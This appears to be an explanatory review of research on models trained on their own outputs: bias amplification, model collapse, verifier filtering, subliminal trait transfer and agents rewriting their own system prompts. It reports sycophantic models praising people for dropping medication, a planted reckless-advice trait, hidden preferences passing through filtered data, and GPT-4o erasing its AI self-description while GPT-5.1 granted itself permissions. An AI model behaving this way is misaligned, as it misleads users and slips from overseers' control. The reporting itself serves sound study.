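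Before any of this training, 46.8 percent of GPT-2's articles leaned right. The share rose to 53.7 percent after training on the balanced human articles and to 67.6 percent by the sixth generation of model-written articles, then levelled off. The centrist share stayed near 35 percent while the models trained on one another's articles, so during those rounds right-leaning articles mostly replaced left-leaning ones.

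Keeping some human writing in the training data stopped the drift. In the tenth generation, 41.9 percent of articles leaned right when every round included 10 percent human articles, and 42.7 percent did when all the earlier data was kept. Both methods also preserved the text's quality. Training five times as long only delayed the drift and made the text worse.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that bias can grow even when quality does not decline. They cite a run that used only centrist articles, in which the centrist share rose from 72.9 to 88.2 percent despite the 10 percent of human writing. But the human articles in that run were all centrist, so the model was moving closer to its human data.

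They also found 3,243 neurons (out of 9,216) whose weights changed along with the slant and 1,033 whose weights changed along with quality. Only 389 were in both groups, which they interpret as evidence of separate mechanisms. However, two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance.

Much of the drift may have come from generating GPT-2's articles by always choosing the most probable next word. If a model gives "illegal immigrants" a 55 percent chance and "undocumented immigrants" 45 percent, it will write "illegal immigrants" every time, and the next generation is never trained on the alternative. The later measurements are also doubtful, because the text had broken down. By the tenth generation, an article about Donald Trump's immigration policy contained long runs of "the president the president," and the labelling program still labelled it right-leaning.

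### Seven traits and three kinds of training

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested newer models and more traits. "Idempotent" means that doing something again changes nothing. They planted one of seven traits in a model by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples:

- bliss, a mystical and gushing tone
- lucky, a superstitious optimism
- hopelessness
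- sycophancy, or flattering the user
- misanthropy
- pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA
- misalignment, in the form of reckless financial advice

A sycophantic model, for instance, might tell someone who has replaced all their books with rocks that this is a "genius move."

After each round, GPT-4o-mini scored the new model's answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100 for trait strength and for coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its strength score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than in the model they had planted it in.

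| Training | Each round starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying chat answers | the original model | traits mostly stayed level or faded |
| Copying documents | the original model | traits grew in 12 of 270 trials |
| Copying documents | the previous model | no clear growth |
| Preferring new answers to old ones | the previous model | most traits tested grew, some to the top of the scale |
| Preferring new answers to old ones | the original model | almost no growth |

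When copying did amplify a trait, small changes in the data usually removed the effect. The lucky trait grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples and used 30 or 40 answers per round. With 26 examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. In one set of document trials, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50.

More data made traits last longer without making them stronger. Bliss stayed about level with 250 or 1,000 answers per round, and it could last for at least 20 rounds. The length of the run matters because the 15-point rule could miss slow growth in a short one. At a gain of 1.02 per round, a score of 40 would reach only 45 after six rounds but 59 after 20.

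Roe and colleagues then repeated the chat experiments that had shown amplification, with different random choices. When they reused the model with the planted trait, 43 of 170 repeats amplified it again. When they planted the trait afresh, only one of 170 did. The second figure may understate how often amplification happens, because planting often failed. For hopelessness, using 16 examples instead of 14 could turn a barely noticeable trait into a moderately strong one, and many of the fresh models therefore had little hopelessness to amplify.

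Traits grew much more consistently under preference training. The method, direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The preferred answer always came from the newest model and the rejected one from the original, as if users liked every update better than the original. Bliss and lucky grew strongly when each round continued from the previous model, and misanthropy grew moderately. Misalignment, probably the most worrying of the four traits tested this way, barely rose.

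### Why copying stops and preference keeps going

Copying has a target. If 40 percent of a model's answers mention luck, a perfect copy will mention luck 40 percent of the time, and so will a copy of that copy. Preference training has no such target, because it rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. A simplified example shows how this can push a trait past its current level:

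1. The original model mentions luck in 30 percent of its answers, and the newest model in 40 percent.
2. The preferred answers therefore mention luck more often, by 10 points. Suppose training adds half of that difference, or 5 points, to whichever model it starts from.
3. If it starts from the newest model, the result is 45 percent. If it starts from the original, the result is 35 percent.
4. In the next round, the difference from the original is 15 points in one case and 5 in the other. The results are 52.5 percent and 32.5 percent.

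After four rounds, the continued model is at about 81 percent, while the restarted one is back near 31. If each round adds a share *s* of the model's excess over the original, that excess is multiplied by 1 + *s* each round when training continues and by *s* when it restarts. The excess can still grow with restarts if training is heavy enough to make *s* larger than 1. Roe and colleagues found some growth after restarts when they combined a large dataset with a learning rate that stayed high, but it stopped after the second round.

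The rule of spread and agreement predicts the same direction of change, because a judge that always picks the newest model's answers favours mentions of luck as long as those answers mention it more than the others do.

Copying is also imperfect in practice. Suppose each round restarts from the original model, and training moves it only 90 percent of the way toward the data it is copying. A trait that begins 10 points above the original model's level would be only about 5 points above it after six rounds. This would explain why planted traits often faded.

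A simulation by Wang and colleagues shows the difference between copying a bias and exaggerating it. They fitted a curve to 100,000 numbers, drew new numbers from it, and fitted the next curve to those. The curve hardly changed over ten generations. When they gave extra weight to numbers that were likely under the previous curve, it drifted towards an earlier bias and became narrower. The same thing happens if a model gives an optimistic answer 60 percent of the time and a different answer 40 percent of the time, and each answer is weighted by its probability. The optimistic share rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69 percent, after one round, then to 84 percent and 96 percent in the next two.

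*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* compares repeated self-training to how human cultures pass on ideas. Roe and colleagues summarise its main result as a proof that biases in a model's starting assumptions will grow. The experiment that supported the proof used preference training, which also amplified traits in Roe and colleagues' own work, so the result contradicts their findings less than it seems to.

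### When the trait ruins the model

Most of the amplified models became worse at talking. The lucky model ended up answering with strings of lucky emojis, and a hopeless one kept repeating "I'm sorry". Roe and colleagues see this as a natural deterrent because a developer would be unlikely to release such a model or train another on its answers.

Continued preference training avoided much of the damage. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. The range of plausible next words widened as the trait grew, so these models weren't just repeating one answer.

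Sycophancy is a worse exception because it could grow through copying while the answers stay fluent. Some of these models praised people for stopping their medication or choosing essential oils over surgery. A check for broken sentences might not reveal the problem, and user ratings might not either, because users may like flattery.

### A bias that nobody planted

Planted traits may behave differently from the biases a model already has. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied the link between gender and occupation in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on 27,752 short biographies from 28 professions, then on biographies it had written itself. In some runs the model wrote these by continuing the opening of a human-written biography, and in others it wrote new ones after seeing three examples.

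Bias here is the gap between the model's accuracy for men and for women when it chooses between a person's real profession and a similar one. The table shows the typical gap across professions, in percentage points.

| Training data | Start | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Completed openings, continued | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
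| Completed openings, restarted | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| New biographies, continued | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| New biographies, restarted | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap grew in the first round of every run that used the model's own writing, and never rose above its starting level in runs that used only human biographies. It could grow a lot. The model initially recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female ones, and after five continued rounds of completing openings, the difference was 43 points, with "physician" as the alternative.

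It is less clear that the bias compounds. When the model completed openings and restarted each round, nearly all of the increase came in the first round. When it wrote new biographies and kept training, the gap almost returned to its starting level. By then it scored 24.6 percent on MMLU, about the same as guessing among four options, so it may have been losing its abilities along with its bias. The results also vary by three or four points between rounds, and only one series is reported for each condition.

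Proskurina and colleagues used a temperature of 0.9, which makes likely words slightly more likely. As with GPT-2, the model's writing was therefore not an exact sample of what it had learned. If one word starts out 1.5 times as likely as another, five rounds of otherwise perfect copying at this temperature would make it about twice as likely. Repeating the experiment at a temperature of 1 would show how much of the growth came from the temperature setting.

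### The loop that runs through users

A model's opinions can also return to it through people. Users pick up opinions from a chatbot and repeat them in conversations and ratings, which developers use to train the next version. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could leave a population confident in false beliefs that are hard to correct.

In their mathematical model, one AI and many users estimate an unknown quantity from noisy evidence. The AI counts each user's stated confidence at a fraction λ₁ of its full weight, and each user counts the AI's at λ₂. Nobody allows for the fact that the AI learned from the users, so everyone's evidence comes back to them looking new, much as it did for the jurors who had all read the same article. With *n* users, one trip around the loop multiplies this recycled confidence by

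*n* × λ₁ × λ₂.

With 100 users and both fractions at 0.1, the product is exactly 1. At or below that level, fresh evidence eventually outweighs recycled confidence, and the estimates converge on the truth. If both fractions rise to 0.11, the product is 1.21, so recycled confidence grows exponentially while fresh evidence arrives at a steady rate, and early errors persist indefinitely.

Qiu and colleagues proved that above the threshold the group has no chance of settling on the exact truth. The error could still be small, since the early mistakes of a hundred people may largely cancel out. A larger user base isn't automatically above the threshold, because people may give a large crowd's opinion less weight than a friend's.

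They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, which were given opinions from a debating forum. Another copy acted as an expert and summarised the group's opinions, and the others read the summary and revised theirs. On all four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, the group ended up near one end of the scale. Simple averaging doesn't explain this, because it would have left a balanced group in the middle. But the copies were told how much to trust the expert, and no model was retrained, so the simulation covers only part of the loop.

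The evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. This variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at each of three switches to a new version. When they followed the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures of variety fell with new versions, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

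The study doesn't directly show that the loop caused these changes. A new version of the chatbot that refused more political questions might have had the same effect, and people's messages can become less varied without their beliefs doing so. The study also didn't test whether anyone's beliefs became less accurate. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred, and suggest randomised experiments, perhaps with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

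### A love of cats in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can spread through training data even after every mention of it has been deleted, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the lists. The copy became more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

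The instruction to love cats slightly changes which digits the model writes. The copy can learn to reproduce those digits by acquiring the preference that produced them.

Nief and colleagues found that this depends heavily on the training method. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that uses relatively little compute, trains a small add-on and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when training changed all the weights.

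The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, a Qwen model named wolves 8.9 percent of the time before training. It was then trained, under instructions that called it ChatGPT, on numbers generated by a model that favored wolves. Afterward, it named wolves 97.9 percent of the time under the same instructions, but only 0.9 percent of the time under instructions that called it Qwen.

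This makes accidental transfer look fragile, at least in open models. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI hasn't published how its fine-tuning service works. The experiments also cover only one round of transfer, from a model instructed to love an animal, so they show that a trait can get past a filter but not that it strengthens from one generation to the next.

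### From small experiments to frontier training

Roe and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the wolf experiment, also used LoRA. They trained models of at most 70 billion parameters on small sets of examples with single questions instead of long conversations. These experiments can show that self-training doesn't necessarily amplify a trait and that continued preference training can amplify one, but not how often either would happen at a company that trains on trillions of words.

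When researchers plant a trait, they know exactly what to look for, but the trait is also more likely to fade. The original model doesn't have it, so restarting from that model pulls each new generation back towards not having it. A bias that the original model already has isn't pulled back in this way. Wang and colleagues and Proskurina and colleagues both studied such biases and found that they grew, although in very small models that overused likely words in their writing.

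Frontier training also involves more selection than these copying experiments did. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages for training language models. Its creators had a Llama model rate pages for educational value, trained a filter on those ratings, and used the filter to choose which pages to keep. A bias in such ratings could affect later models even if people wrote every page.

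In preference training, real users probably wouldn't choose the newest answer every time. They might enjoy a warmer chatbot for a few updates and then find it cloying, and the warmth would stop growing. Copying would still pass on whatever warmth the model had by then. More data made Roe and colleagues' copies more faithful.

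## When does training on generated data make models collapse?

Repeated copying can lose information even when nothing favours one answer over another. Each copy is made from a limited sample of the previous one, so whatever the sample misses is also missing from later copies. The simplest example is a bell curve.

### Fitting a bell curve to its own samples

Suppose adult heights in a country follow a bell curve with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. A statistician measures 100 people, fits a bell curve to the results and throws the measurements away. She then draws 100 imaginary heights from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats.

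The average drifts randomly from round to round. If the current curve has variance σ², the average of *n* samples differs from the curve's average by a random amount with variance σ²/*n*. In the first round, this error is typically 1 cm. The next curve is centred on the wrong average, and nothing in the process corrects the error.

The curve also gets narrower. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the samples most probable. Its estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own average, which comes out slightly too small:

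1. Let *x̄* be the samples' average and μ the curve's. Then Σ(*xᵢ* − μ)² = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² + *n*(*x̄* − μ)².
2. The left side is *n*σ² on average, and the last term is *n* × σ²/*n*, or σ².
3. That leaves (*n* − 1)σ² for Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)², and dividing by *n* gives

expected new variance = (1 − 1/*n*) × old variance.

With 100 samples, each generation keeps 99 percent of the variance on average, so about 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left after 100 generations. By then the mean has drifted by about 8 cm, measured as a standard deviation across many runs of the loop.

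A few runs in which the curve stayed wide raise the average to 37 percent. The median run keeps only about 13 percent of the variance. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* keeps the expected variance constant, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proved that the curve still narrows to nothing in practically every run. Random ups and downs don't cancel when they multiply. A 20 percent rise in variance followed by a 20 percent fall leaves 1.2 × 0.8, or 96 percent, of the original. The number of generations the collapse takes grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, *n*.

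In the loop formula, an error in the average has a gain of 1, so each round carries it forward without amplifying it. The average still drifts because each round also adds a new random error.

### Why rare cases vanish first

If a word appears on average once in every thousand words, a sample of 1,000 words has a 37 percent chance of not containing it. If it doesn't contain the word, a model that only counts words will give that word a probability of zero, so neither this model nor later ones trained only on its output can generate it.

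Suresh and colleagues derived a formula for how long words survive in such a loop. The table applies it to rare words.

| Times the word appears in the original text | Chance it survives 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

A word's expected share stays the same from round to round, so the loop isn't biased against rare words. A word's chance of eventually being the only one left equals its original share. Rare words disappear first because they start closer to zero, and a word that reaches zero can't come back. In a real model, the rare cases might be an uncommon disease or a minority dialect.

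### The experiment that made the idea known

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, brought the idea to wide attention in the journal *Nature*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. They name three sources of error:

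- **Finite samples.** This is the main source, and the only one in the word-counting example. It disappears as the samples become infinitely large.
- **Limited models.** A single bell curve fitted to the heights of toddlers and adults will put many people at heights that few of them have. More data won't help. But if this were the only kind of error, it would happen only once, because a bell curve can copy another bell curve perfectly.
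- **Imperfect training.** The training procedure may not find the best model available, even with unlimited data.

In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then read each block of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and wrote the next 64. They used the resulting dataset, which was as large as the original, to train the next generation of the model.

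OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among for each token, so lower is better. Later generations scored worse than 34, though they had still learned part of the task.

The text itself broke down more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later generations produced more of the text that the first model was most likely to produce, but also some that it would almost never have produced. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10 percent of the original data in every round, performance declined only slightly.

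As in the GPT-2 experiment on political slant, the text-generation method may have caused some of the loss. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling from everything the model might write.

### Replacing data or adding to it

In these loops, each generation's output replaces most or all of the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that existing internet data remains available after a model is trained. They compared replacement with accumulation, in which each round adds new synthetic data to all the earlier data.

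The mathematical case is linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of inputs. For example, an ice cream shop might estimate how many more cones it sells for each extra degree of temperature. The shop makes its first estimate from real records, uses it to generate imaginary sales with random noise, and then estimates again. Let *eₙ* be the error that the noise in round *n* would add if the shop used only that round's data.

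Under replacement, the *n*th estimate is the previous one plus an error *eₙ*, so after *n* rounds the total error is *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *eₙ*. If the errors are independent and each has variance *V*, the expected squared error is *nV*.

Under accumulation, the shop has *n* equally large batches by round *n*. The earlier *n* − 1 batches together give the previous estimate, and the new batch alone would give the previous estimate plus *eₙ*. Fitting all of them averages the two in proportion to their size:

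((*n* − 1) × previous + (previous + *eₙ*))/*n* = previous + *eₙ*/*n*.

The total error is now *e*₁ + *e*₂/2 + *e*₃/3 + …, and its expected square is

*V* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds π²/6 times *V*, or about 1.64*V*.

The larger dataset explains only part of the improvement from accumulating data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a loop that discards the old data but generates enough synthetic data each round to match the size of the accumulated dataset. Its error grows more slowly than under ordinary replacement but has no upper limit.

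| Expected squared error, in units of *V* | Round 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the data | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Replace it with ever larger synthetic datasets | 1 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Accumulate | 1 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

By round 100, real records make up only 1 percent of the accumulated data, and the error is still bounded. But accumulation doesn't correct errors. The first error, *e*₁, stays in the estimate at full size, and later errors matter less only because each new batch is a smaller share of the data.

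Gerstgrasser and colleagues found much the same in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on short children's stories. Replacing the stories each round with newly generated ones made the models worse, while adding the generated stories to the existing ones left the models as good as before or slightly better. The original stories, which served as the real data, were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

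Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated pictures of faces. With replacement, the model ended up drawing practically the same face every time. Accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but the model no longer seemed to draw glasses and accessories, and its error still rose slowly.

### What counts as collapse

Researchers can look at the same result and disagree about whether a model has collapsed, because they define collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of it in 28 papers. Some count any increase in error as collapse, while others count only a catastrophic increase or one that continues without limit. Still others look for lost variety, missing rare cases, or invented material that doesn't resemble the real data. In one experiment, the error of a face generator doubled by the fifth round and then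 levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the same graph showed that accumulation had prevented collapse.

The *Nature* experiment is ambiguous in the same way. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity did not grow without limit but levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. However, the experiment also produced text about blue-tailed jackrabbits, which counts as invented material.

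Shumailov and colleagues also proved that the expected error of a repeatedly fitted bell curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes entirely from drift in the curve's average, not from the loss of rare cases. In practically every run, though, the curve becomes so narrow that its average stops moving. The expected error keeps growing because of a few increasingly rare runs in which the curve stays wide. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore defines collapse by what happens in a single run, since a company training a large model will see only one.

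Schaeffer and colleagues also ask how long collapse would take. In the word-counting loop, the expected number of rounds until only one word is left grows in proportion to the amount of data. With roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing collapse. But this calculation includes only sampling error, and OPT-125m's output had degenerated into text about jackrabbits after nine rounds.

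They forecast that error won't rise catastrophically as long as synthetic data accumulates alongside real data, but that models will lose some rare cases. They don't know how many or how quickly. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so this isn't an independent assessment of that paper, but the distinction between average error and rare cases seems right. A model could lose every mention of a rare disease and its average score would hardly change.

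### When keeping the old data isn't enough

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, extended the case for accumulation well beyond linear regression. They proved that if each round's sample is large enough, maximum-likelihood models stay close to the truth even as the real share of the data falls towards zero. The required sample size grows very slowly with the number of rounds. The main condition is smoothness, meaning that a small change in a model's parameters changes its output only slightly.

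They also gave an example without smoothness, in which the real data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model can also put a little weight on numbers between 2 and 3, including on one spike that becomes extremely narrow as its weight increases.

1. The first model fits *n* real numbers almost perfectly. It puts a weight of only about 1/(4*n*) on the region between 2 and 3.
2. It generates *n* new numbers. There is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one of them falls in that region.
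3. If one does, the next model can make that number enormously probable by placing a narrow spike on it. Maximum likelihood rewards this so heavily that the model gives the spike far too much weight, even though all the real numbers are still in the data.

This collapse happens at the second model, however large *n* is. Barzilai and Shamir deliberately chose an extreme example, and they think neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. Still, the example shows that keeping the old data does not by itself guarantee that models will avoid collapse.

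Accumulation can also fail before anyone fits a model. Researchers with thousands of variables often start by screening out those that seem irrelevant. Zhang and Chen (2026) tested this step in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, using a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene measurements. As models supplied the labels for later rounds, the ranking of the genes drifted away from the ranking based on real labels. Once screening drops a relevant gene, no later model can use it. In their theory, accumulation prevents this loss only if the relevant variables still rank first in the pooled data; if the ranking has reversed, a larger sample makes the wrong ranking more precise.

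### How much fresh data is enough

Unlike old data, new real data can shrink errors the model has already made. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, studied this in diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In each round, a share α of the training data is new real data, and the current model generates the rest.

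If a tenth of the data is fresh, the gap between the training data and reality is only nine tenths of the gap between the model and reality. The researchers' measure of error behaves like a squared distance, so it falls to 0.9², or 81 percent. An error from *m* generations ago therefore counts for only

(1 − α)²ᵐ

of its original size. This is a loop with a gain of (1 − α)², and if every round adds the same new error, the total settles at that error divided by 1 − (1 − α)². The table leaves out the constants in the researchers' result.

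| Fresh share of each round's data | Left of an error after 1 round | After 10 rounds | Long-run total, in units of one round's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 82% | 50 |
| 10% | 81% | 12% | 5.3 |
| 50% | 25% | under 0.001% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 1% | practically nothing | 1.01 |

No share of fresh data is safe in every case. Ten percent may be enough if each round adds a tiny error, but if each round adds a large one, five times that error is still a serious problem. In Khelifa and colleagues' simulation, a model trained on 10 percent fresh data got steadily worse over 20 generations, one with 50 percent got moderately worse, and one with 90 percent stayed stable. The 10 percent model's output spread out, whereas the bell curve narrowed, so a check for lost variety alone could miss this kind of collapse.

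The formula applies when each round's error is small, and it assumes that the fresh data come from the original source. This assumption is hard to guarantee on the web. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes recovery from collapse as nearly impossible. That is true of a closed loop, where a lost word cannot return, but the word can return if somebody has kept the original data or can collect more.

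A model can also avoid collapse without training on real data itself. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model collapses if there is a path to it from another model that receives no information from a stable source. A student trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if its teacher learns only from stable sources.

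### What a verifier adds, and where it leads

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes, and they often use a verifier to choose which outputs to keep. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the verifier is slightly wrong.

Suppose the true value of a quantity is 10, but a verifier estimates it as 11 and accepts any answer within 4 of that estimate, from 7 to 15. If a model's answers are scattered around 14, the verifier will reject many of the high ones and hardly any of the low ones, so the accepted answers will average less than 14. If a model's answers are centred on 8, the verifier will reject mostly low ones, so the accepted answers will average more than 8. Although the verifier only accepts or rejects answers, training on the accepted ones pulls both models towards its estimate of 11.

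The table shows each model's distance from the truth if every round halves its distance from 11.

| Model starts at | Error at start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.38 | 1.09 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 10.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1 |

The model that starts at 8 improves for two rounds, passes the true value and then gets worse. A developer who stopped testing after the second round would think the method worked very well. The model that starts at 10.4 is already better than its verifier, so the verifier only makes it worse.

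Yi and colleagues proved that, in linear regression, filtering generated data with a verifier helps at first, mainly because it removes random errors, and this benefit outweighs the harm from a small bias in the verifier. Over many rounds, the model converges on the verifier's estimate, provided that the amount of accepted data keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the final estimate. If the verifier has no bias, the model converges on the truth.

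They also trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits and had it produce more. The verifier was a separate model trained on up to 60,000 real digits, and it kept the most realistic tenth of the output. After 40 rounds with the strongest verifier, the generator scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image error. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 digits scored 17.6. Without filtering, the images became much worse, and with verifiers trained on fewer digits, the images stopped improving early or got worse again.

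The strongest verifier was trained on 120 times as many real digits as the generator, so the improvement came from outside information that reached the generator through the verifier's verdicts. In a test on news summaries, the verifier compared each summary with one written by a person, which gave it even more outside information.

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, found that when training updates only some of a model's parameters, tightening the verifier's standard can first lower the model's error and then raise it, even if the verifier makes no mistakes. The error rises because fewer answers pass, which leaves the model less to learn from. They also found that some randomness in the answers helps. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, a strict verifier mostly accepts answers to questions the model already gets right, and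 training on those teaches it little. When the answers vary enough and enough of them pass, repeatedly retraining the whole model on strictly checked answers shrinks its initial error by a roughly constant factor each round.

Filtering can also remove rare cases. Yi and colleagues' verifier judged each image on its own, without checking the variety of the accepted images, and it rejected more of the kinds the generator drew poorly. They had the verifier choose the best tenth of the images of each digit separately, because otherwise the easiest digits would have dominated the training data.

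## What happens when AI agents rewrite their own instructions and memory?

An AI agent can change how it behaves without retraining. Most agents begin each conversation with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions, and many also save notes or write small programs to reuse later. If an agent edits any of these, the edits affect its next task, and the edited agent may then choose the next edit.

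If Omohundro is right, an agent that can foresee the effects of its edits will improve its methods and keep its values.

### Six models edit their own prompts

The most direct test of this is *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, in which six models each started with an empty system prompt. In each round, the model drafted a new prompt and tested it in conversations with a copy of itself. It then adopted the draft, discarded it, or announced that it had finished. The model was told to make itself better in some runs and happier in others, and in the rest it was given no goal. Each model had three runs under each instruction, normally with a limit of 20 versions.

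| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop (of 9) | Average versions adopted | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 3.0 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 12.6 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 13.7 | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 17.7 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 18.0 | 3.6% |

Whether a run stopped depended more on the model than on the instruction. Both Claude models stopped in every run. In one run, Claude Opus tried its first prompt in 19 scenarios, couldn't find a change that would clearly help, and left the prompt unchanged. GPT-4o adopted almost every revision it wrote. The researcher let one GPT-4o run continue past the limit to see whether it would ever finish, and the model was still editing at version 101.

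Gemini rejected 44 percent of its drafts but finished only two runs, so rejecting drafts isn't enough to make a model stop. When told to make itself happier, it kept inventing personas that criticised the previous one. It replaced the Weaver with the Gardener on the grounds that a tapestry doesn't grow, then returned to the Weaver a few versions later.

Other models also kept changing their prompts, but in different ways. GPT-4o's prompts stayed at 200 to 300 words in the long run, but about 30 percent of the words were new each time. Grok-4, told to improve, once added "health literacy" to a list and called the result "a genuine step forward." GPT-5.1, told to become happier, kept adding permissions for itself (to feel glad, to stop, to like how it works) until one prompt reached 2,813 words. In terms of the loop formula, Grok-4 and GPT-5.1 were accumulating material, but nothing suggests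 that each addition made the next one larger.

GPT-4o drifted furthest in a single direction. In one happiness run, an early prompt included a statement that, as an AI, it doesn't experience emotions as people do. By version 10, GPT-4o had deleted every mention of being an AI, and by the end the prompt described finding "deep joy" in "the boundless dance of existence."

### Did the edits help?

The researcher also checked whether the edits in the improvement runs were improvements. For each edit in a sample, the researcher took a question the model had used for testing and generated two answers, one with the older prompt and one with the newer. The model, using the older prompt, then judged the answers without being told which was which. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a win counted only if the same answer won both times.

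GPT-4o's edits made no detectable difference in any of 20 comparisons. For GPT-5.1, the older prompt won eight times and the newer one three times, with seven comparisons undecided. The judge often preferred the older prompt's shorter and more concrete answers. Claude Opus did best, with seven wins for the newer prompt and one for the older, but most of the Claude models' wins came from their first prompt. Of their six later edits, two were better than the older prompt, two were worse and two were indistinguishable from it.

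These results are weaker than they look. GPT-4o reversed all 20 of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, which would also happen if it picked whichever answer came first. A better judge might have found differences. If GPT-5.1's old and new prompts were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur by chance about 23 percent of the time.

The models also never considered, in any of 631 explanations and test notes, that an apparent improvement might be luck, and they never repeated a test to find out. An agent that adopts a new prompt because one answer looked good will accumulate many changes that do nothing and a few that do harm.

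### Did the values last?

Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model. They were already in the first version, and GPT-4o kept this shared vocabulary through more than 100 edits. No model gave itself a goal of deceiving people or gaining power, even when it had no instructions about what to aim for.

The wording was less stable. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped its words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. One Claude Sonnet run cut a 269-word prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The shorter prompt doesn't mention helpfulness, though Claude presumably remained helpful because of its training.

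The same point limits what we can conclude from the lasting values. When the researcher asked five of the models about their values without any self-editing, each model's answers resembled its own final prompts more than another model's. The values therefore probably came from training. Self-editing didn't change the weights, so a model could have kept writing "honesty" into its prompts for another thousand rounds.

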